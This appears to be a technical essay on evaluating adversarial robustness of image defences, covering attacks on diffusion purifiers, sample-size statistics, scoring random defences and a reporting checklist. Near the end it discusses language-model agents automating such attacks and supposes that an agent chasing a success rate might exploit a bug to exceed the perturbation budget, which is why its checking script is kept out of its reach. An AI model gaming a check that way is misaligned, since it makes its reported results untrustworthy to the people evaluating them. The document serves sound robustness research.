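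Computing gradients through a shortened purifier takes less computation. With steps ten times as long, DiffPure needs 10 network runs per copy instead of 100. In a majority vote over ten copies, attacks using this approximation left 43.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.45% for the exact gradient. Kassis and colleagues see no practical advantage in the extra speed, because attackers can prepare their images in advance, but it does matter to an evaluator with one GPU and several settings to try.

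### Running times

Kassis and colleagues timed DiffPure on the same GPU. An attack step here includes purification, classification and the gradient.

| Image | Copies | Purification only | One attack step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.3 s | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.5 s | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 26.5 s | 53 s |
| ImageNet | 1 | 7 s | 16 s |
| ImageNet | 8 | 25 s | 75 s |

Attacking ten copies of a CIFAR-10 image takes no longer than attacking one, because a single small image leaves most of the GPU idle. The paper's claimed speed-up of up to 41 times comes from this. Computing 128 gradients one after another would take 128 × 17 seconds, while computing them together takes 53 seconds. On ImageNet, the same calculation (8 × 16 / 75) gives a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because a few large images already keep the GPU busy.

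The figure of 41 also applies only to an attacker working on one image at a time. An older implementation could fill the GPU with 128 different images, process one copy of each, and repeat this 128 times per step. That also takes 53 seconds per image per step. The new arrangement still has an advantage because the attack on each image can stop as soon as it succeeds, without waiting for the rest of the batch.

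Each step takes 53 seconds, so 100 steps take 88 minutes. The pixel attack failed on 122 of the 256 CIFAR-10 images defended by DiffPure with a 128-copy vote. Each of those images went through all 100 steps, and together they account for about 7.5 days on one GPU. On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues averaged 16 draws in two batches of eight, so a step took about 150 seconds. The attack on DeiT-S with DiffPure failed on 84 images, which would have needed about 15 days at 100 steps each.

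With early stopping, it takes less computation to show that a defence fails than to show that it holds. The attack has to run to the end on nearly every image when the defence keeps 90% accuracy, and on none when accuracy falls to zero.

### What a small sample can show

*TARO* uses fewer images to test attacks that need more computation: 512 per trial in the main PGD tests, 128 for AutoAttack, and 64 per trial for the filter attack.

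Measured robust accuracy varies with the choice of test images. A 95% confidence interval gives a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of such experiments. With p for the measured share, n for the number of images and z = 1.96, Wilson's version of the interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Unlike the simpler textbook formula, it still works when the measured share is zero.

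| Test images | Measured 0% | Measured 50% | Measured about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 to 5.7% | 38 to 62% | 81 to 96% |
| 100 | 0 to 3.7% | 40 to 60% | 83 to 94% |
| 256 | 0 to 1.5% | 44 to 56% | 86 to 93% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.4% | 47 to 53% | 88 to 92% |
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.04% | 49 to 51% | 89 to 91% |

If the three trials of the filter attack used different images, TARO-2-AA's 90.1% comes from 192 images and the interval is 85% to 94%. If they reused the same 64 images, the interval is closer to the one in the first row. AAOpt, the rival purifier, is at 85.4%, and 192 images give it an overlapping interval of 80% to 90%. Distinguishing 90% from 85% reliably would take nearly 700 images for each purifier, or fewer if both faced the same images and the evaluator compared the results image by image.

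*TARO* reports "± 1.5%" for TARO-2-AA, which is the standard deviation across three trials, not a confidence interval. If each trial used a different set of 64 images, sampling alone would typically produce a standard deviation of 3.7 points at 90% accuracy, so either the three results happened to fall close together or the trials shared images.

A larger test may have been feasible. *TARO* reports that TARO-2-AA takes 1.45 seconds to run five purification steps on a batch of 128 images. At that speed, the forward purifications for all three trials of the filter attack would take about five hours in full batches. Computing gradients would make this two or three times as long, and the evaluation ran its random draws one after another, which may have slowed it further. Even so, one GPU could probably test several hundred images in a few days.

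Kassis and colleagues said they left out error bars because calculating them would have required too much computation. That is a fair reason not to repeat every attack with fresh noise, but they could have calculated a Wilson interval from just the accuracy and the number of images. Their main result doesn't depend on error bars, because an accuracy of 0% on 256 images makes a true accuracy above 1.5% unlikely.

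The paper says that the gap between the shortened purifier and the exact gradient, 4.3 points or 11 images, "unequivocally" proves the exact gradient's advantage. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many images the two attacks gave different results on, and the two totals don't show that number. If the attacks differed on only those 11 images, chance would produce such a one-sided split about once in 1,000 times. If they differed on 51 images, with the exact gradient ahead by 31 to 20, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

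None of these intervals accounts for the error from using a weak attack. The 62% accuracy of Ensemble everything everywhere under AutoAttack would have been just as misleading with 10,000 images, while 100 images were enough to show that a better attack reduced accuracy to about 11%. When computing time is short, strengthening the attack usually matters more than adding images, at least until the remaining differences are only a few percentage points.

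### Does a slow attack make a model robust?

Athalye and colleagues object to capping the attacker's computation, for instance at a few thousand iterations, because making adversarial examples slower to find doesn't remove them. A cap of 5,000 gradient computations would have ruled out the PGD attack that reduced the accuracy of Ensemble everything everywhere to 11%.

Estimates of how much computation an attack needs also tend to assume that the attacker will use the method that needs the most. Random resizing and padding has 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, so an exact average over all of them would need 12,528 gradients at every step. But the attacker can average over a random sample instead. The error of that average depends on how much the gradients vary and how many are sampled, and hardly at all on how many combinations exist. This is why EOT could break the defence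 after its designers had ruled out such an attack as needing too much computation. BPDA likewise avoided most of the computation that the PixelDefend paper had cited as an obstacle.

A heavy defence also requires a lot of computation from the defender. A 100-step attack on DiffPure with 128 copies takes about as long as 200 ordinary predictions with the same vote. Doubling the length of the purifier would double both times. The defender has to purify every input, while the attacker only has to process the images that matter to the attack. A service that received a million CIFAR-sized pictures a day would need about 300 such GPUs just to purify them.

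The argument is weaker when the attacker has to go through the defender's own system, because the defender can protect it by capping the number of attempts. A login check, for example, can block an account after ten failed attempts. If a random defence misclassifies a particular adversarial image 1% of the time, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. Kassis and colleagues point out that no such cap exists in settings such as spam and phishing, where a sender can keep trying.

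A query limit restricts the attacker's access, so the threat model should state the exact limit. The limit protects the system only against attackers who need more queries than it allows. Someone who has the model's weights can run the whole search without querying the system, and a transfer attacker needs only a substitute model and a single submission.

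## How should these attacks be used in a robustness evaluation?

An evaluator should run a transformed search near the end of an evaluation, after pixel attacks stop making progress. If the transformed search comes first and succeeds, the evaluator can't tell whether the new variables were needed. The evaluator also learns little from a failure at that stage, because the transformation may exclude adversarial examples that a pixel attack would find.

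### The order of the tests

1. Write down the claim: the dataset, the accuracy, the distance and budget, and what the attacker knows. For a random defence, add how often the attacker may submit an image and how the system turns its random draws into one label.
2. Run AutoAttack.
3. Look for signs of gradient masking, and plant adversarial examples as Zimmermann and colleagues do to see whether the attack finds them.
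4. Build the strongest possible pixel attack, with correct gradients and enough random draws.
5. Add a transformed search whose map suits the way the defence works, and run the same search on pixels as a control.
6. Count an image as robust only if every attack within the budget fails on it.

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defender has fully specified the defence. If the defender changes the model in response to the results, the evaluator has to start again from step 2.

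AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. This is a useful hint about whether steps 3 to 5 will find more adversarial examples. *RobustBench* explains that the rule was prompted by a model with a claimed accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and more than ten points of the drop came from Square Attack alone. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

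For step 4, the best advice is to keep the attack simple. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences with attacks that were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the defences' own papers. Even when a defence works on frequencies, the attack doesn't necessarily have to. One of the 13 defences rebuilds each image from its largest cosine coefficients, to protect against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. Its preprocessor was fully differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an ordinary pixel attack through it. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended model.

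The evaluator also has to know when the pixel attack has converged. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed on any more images. For a randomized defence, they suggest fixing the random numbers first. If the attack still fails, it has a problem that averaging over the randomness won't fix. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back.

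### Why the worst attack on each image is the right summary

Suppose three attacks with the same budget run on the same ten images. In this invented table, 1 means the model still classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 means it doesn't.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
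| Adaptive pixel attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Low-frequency search | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Lowest value for each image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **20%** |

With cₐ(i) for the entry of attack a on image i, the last row is

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ cₐ(i)

The strongest single attack leaves accuracy at 50%, but that figure applies to an attacker who must choose one method before seeing any image. Robust accuracy is supposed to measure how often a white-box attacker fails, and a white-box attacker can try all three attacks on each image and keep whichever works.

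The low-frequency search does no better than AutoAttack by itself, but it fools the model on images 7 and 8, which both pixel attacks missed, and so lowers the combined accuracy from 40% to 20%. Readers can't work this out from the totals alone. If two attacks leave accuracies of 50% and 60%, the combined accuracy could be anything between 10% and 50%, so papers should report the results for each image.

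Carlini and colleagues note that the per-image figure is often very close to the result of the strongest attack. For example, Zhang and colleagues combined two pixel attacks that shared most of their design, and the pair did barely better than the stronger attack alone. A transformed search is worth adding when it fails on different images than the pixel attacks do.

Only attacks that respect the claimed budget belong in the same minimum.

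### Choosing the map

Tramèr and colleagues found that papers often reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without asking how it should change for the new one. Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with latent searches and frequency masks. Before running such an attack, they should be able to explain why its transformation should help against the defence being tested. Most such explanations can be checked with little effort.

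| Defence | Map to try | Check before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Usually none; low frequencies as an inexpensive extra | That the pixel attack has converged |
| JPEG, median filter or trained denoiser | The frequency bands that survive; for JPEG, its own 8 × 8 cosine patterns | How much of a small perturbation in each band passes through |
| Projection onto a generator's range | That generator's latent code, with a margin | Whether the defence leaves generated pictures almost unchanged, and whether one lies within the budget of each test image |
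| Diffusion purifier | Low frequencies, or learned filters with a free perturbation | The same band test, averaged over the noise |
| Random cropping or resizing | Low frequencies, after EOT | Whether the averaged gradient lies mostly in the kept band |
| Unusual voting rule | None | Whether attacking the mean of the predictions works |

For the band test, the evaluator passes an image x and a slightly changed copy x + δ through the preprocessor g with the same random numbers, and computes

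‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

for several random δ from each band. A ratio near zero means that the preprocessor removes typical changes in that band. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a good attack, because the classifier may be insensitive to what gets through.

### Tuning without favouring the defence

Transformed searches are easy to tune badly because they have no standard settings. A step of 2/255 in pixel space changes each pixel by at most two intensity levels, but a step of 0.01 in a latent code could change pixels by half a level or by fifty. It's easier to choose the step by its effect on the image, starting with one that uses about a tenth of the perturbation budget and then trying values several times larger and smaller.

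Before attacking the defence, the evaluator should check that the new search works. Carlini and colleagues recommend running any new attack on models that are known to be insecure or have deliberately been made so. If a latent search can't fool an undefended classifier within the budget, its failure against a purifier is not evidence that the purifier is robust. If the defence has an adjustable strength, the evaluator can also weaken it, for instance by shortening the purification, and check that accuracy under attack falls as it should.

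An evaluator can fairly tune the attack on the test images when the defence is deterministic. An adversarial example within the perturbation budget is valid however the attacker found it, and a real attacker could tune the search for each image too. When comparing two searches, the evaluator needs separate tuning images, because otherwise the search that gets more trials would have an advantage. If the defence is random, the evaluator still needs to compute the final score with fresh random draws.

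### The matched control

The easiest way to build the control is to replace h(z) with x + z in the finished code for the transformed search. This keeps the loss, the repaired gradient, the random draws, the optimiser and the penalty for exceeding the budget the same. The step size has to change, so both searches should get the same number of tuning trials.

Suppose that the pixel search and the transformed search are run on the same 200 images. Both succeed on 90 images, only the pixel search succeeds on another 6, and only the transformed search succeeds on another 18. Accuracy is then 52% under the pixel search, 46% under the transformed search and 43% under the two together. Only the 24 images on which the searches disagree help show which is better. If the searches were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time.

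Any second attack, even a repeat of the first, fools a few new images, so the evaluator should also rerun the pixel search from new random starting points. If the rerun fools seven images that the first run missed, roughly seven of the 18 can be attributed to the extra computation and about 11 to the map.

AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images where all previous attacks failed. This gives the correct per-image minimum, but it doesn't show which images both searches would succeed on. For the control, both searches have to run on the same images, including those where the other has already succeeded.

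If the transformed search uses an LPIPS limit, the control is a pixel search with that limit.

### Scoring a random defence

Let p be the chance that a random defence misclassifies a given attacked image on one draw. Evaluators score such a defence in three ways:

- One draw: the image counts as correct with probability 1 − p.
- Worst of N: the image counts only if all N draws are correct, which has probability (1 − p)ᴺ.
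- Majority vote: the image counts if more than half of the N draws are correct.

Take 100 attacked images in three groups, with N = 11. The entries show the expected accuracy in each group.

| Group | Images | p | One draw | Worst of 11 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly affected | 50 | 2% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Sometimes fooled | 30 | 20% | 80% | 9% | 99% |
| Mostly fooled | 20 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 8% |
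| All | 100 | | **79%** | **43%** | **81%** |

The attack and the model are the same in all three columns. Which column applies depends on the system being tested. The one-draw column applies if the system accepts each picture only once, the worst-of-N column if an attacker can resubmit the picture, and the majority column only if the deployed system takes a majority vote.

The usual practice of testing a single purified copy of each image gives an unbiased estimate of average single-draw accuracy over a test set, provided that the copy is drawn afresh after the attacker has fixed the image. Kassis and colleagues call this practice statistically invalid, which is too strong for that average. But one draw doesn't show how reliably the model classifies a particular image, and the test ignores the attacker's ability to resubmit the same image.

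Worst-of-N accuracy needs a baseline without an attack. Even if the 2% group were untouched photographs, 20% of them would still count as broken. Tramèr and colleagues found a more extreme case, a defence that misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time.

The per-image minimum can understate robustness for the same reason. If ten useless attacks each get one draw at p = 5%, at least one appears to succeed on 40% of images. The evaluator can prevent this by using one set of draws to pick the most damaging attack for each image and a new set to score it. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the model had already misclassified, because a random model might get them right on another draw.

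A persistent attacker may still succeed even when many draws are correct. If 128 fresh draws are all correct, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that p, the probability of an incorrect draw, is below about 3/128, or 2.3%.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) concludes that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible, and that a truly robust defence loses nothing by becoming deterministic. Testing a deterministic version is useful even if the deployed one stays random. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed of their defence on MNIST, its clean accuracy didn't change, but the attack's success rate rose from 90% to 100%, because the earlier failures had been due to noise in the defence's outputs.

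### How this compares with published guidance

The checklist of Carlini and colleagues contains most of steps 1 to 4 and the per-image minimum, but no item for a change of variables. In it, they ask for a diverse set of attacks and warn that several nearly identical ones add little. A transformed search is one way to get that diversity. They also ask readers not to follow the list mechanically, because an ineffective defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all.

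Tramèr and colleagues put more weight on the evaluator's judgement. Nearly all of the 13 defences they examined came with an adaptive evaluation, and all of those evaluations were too weak. The tools needed to break the defences already existed, so the problem was how evaluators had used them. Two of their recommendations apply directly to transformed searches. Evaluators should add complexity only after simpler attacks fail, and they should check that a higher loss means a stronger attack, because a change of variables can't fix a search if its loss fails that check.

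RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, restricts which models it accepts instead of extending its attacks. The rules on *RobustBench*'s software page exclude models with zero gradients, an optimisation loop or a random forward pass, and the last of these rules out diffusion purifiers. The restrictions seem sensible for the models it accepts. The top CIFAR-10 entry on that page is an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a new map is unlikely to lower that figure much.

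### Can anyone compare evaluations that use different maps?

If each evaluator chooses a different map, the resulting robust accuracies come from different tests. Model A might score 50% and model B 60% because someone spent a month attacking A but not B. *RobustBench* raises this problem with adaptive attacks in general, which are time-consuming and by definition not standardised.

A fixed set of attacks can rank models in the wrong order even though every model faces the same test. AutoAttack, for example, ranked Ensemble everything everywhere above many adversarially trained models that would have easily outperformed it under a better attack.

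Reporting two numbers works in practice. *RobustBench* lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack in one column and the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found in another. Readers can use the first to compare models under equal conditions and the second as the best current estimate of each model's robustness. Results from a transformed search belong in the second column, and if the code is public, others can run the search on rival models.

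The objection still has some force, because a low accuracy is final once someone has checked the images, but a high one may only mean that few people have tried to attack the model. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, about one re-evaluated earlier ones. A claim that one model is more robust than another therefore requires comparable effort in attacking both, and the evaluator should report how many attacks and settings they tried on each.

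### Can software do the adaptive part?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how well language-model agents could attack defended models. They gave the agents the code of 75 image defences, 51 from published research and 24 rewritten as clear exercises for students. An attack succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half of its clean value within a standard ℓ∞ budget.

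The best agent on the research code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of 51 defences (21%) and on 13 of the 24 exercises (54%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the exercises, with 18 of 24 (75%), but worse on the research code, where the paper gives 13% in one place and 17% in another.

| Stage reached by the best agent | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Runs the model correctly | 31 |
| Obtains a gradient through it | 22 |
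| Makes a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Makes PGD work | 11 |

Most failures came before the attack itself, often because the code was old or awkward. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow library. When PGD failed because the gradient was misleading, the agent never found a correct fix. A human evaluator would consider BPDA or a change of variables at that point.

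It is hard to judge the agents' skill from their success rates, because a robust model lowers the rate however good the agent is. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a perfect attack might barely count as a success. The tests also used agents built on models from early 2025, and current agents would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing defences.

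Much of the work in a transformed evaluation is already easy to hand to an agent, including the band tests, the step-size search and the matched control. But an agent that optimises a success rate may find a bug that lets images exceed the perturbation budget as readily as it finds an adversarial example, so it shouldn't be able to edit the script that checks the finished images.

### What to report

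- The claim under test, with its distance, budget and assumptions about the attacker.
- Clean accuracy, the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them.
- The AutoAttack result and any warnings it printed.
- The results of the masking tests, including an attack with no limit on the perturbation.
- For the pixel attack, the loss, the gradient method, the steps, restarts and random draws, and accuracy after doubling the steps.
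- For the transformed search, the map h, the reason for choosing it, its starting point, and how it keeps images within the budget.
- All settings tried for each search, including those that failed.
- The matched control: how many images both searches fooled, how many only one did, and how many new ones a repeat of the pixel search added.
- The per-image minimum over all attacks within the claimed budget, with a confidence interval, and separate results for any other budget.
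- For a random defence, the scoring rule, the number of fresh draws, and the same score on unattacked images.
- The computing time per image.
- The finished adversarial images, the per-image results, the model's weights, and an independent script that checks them.
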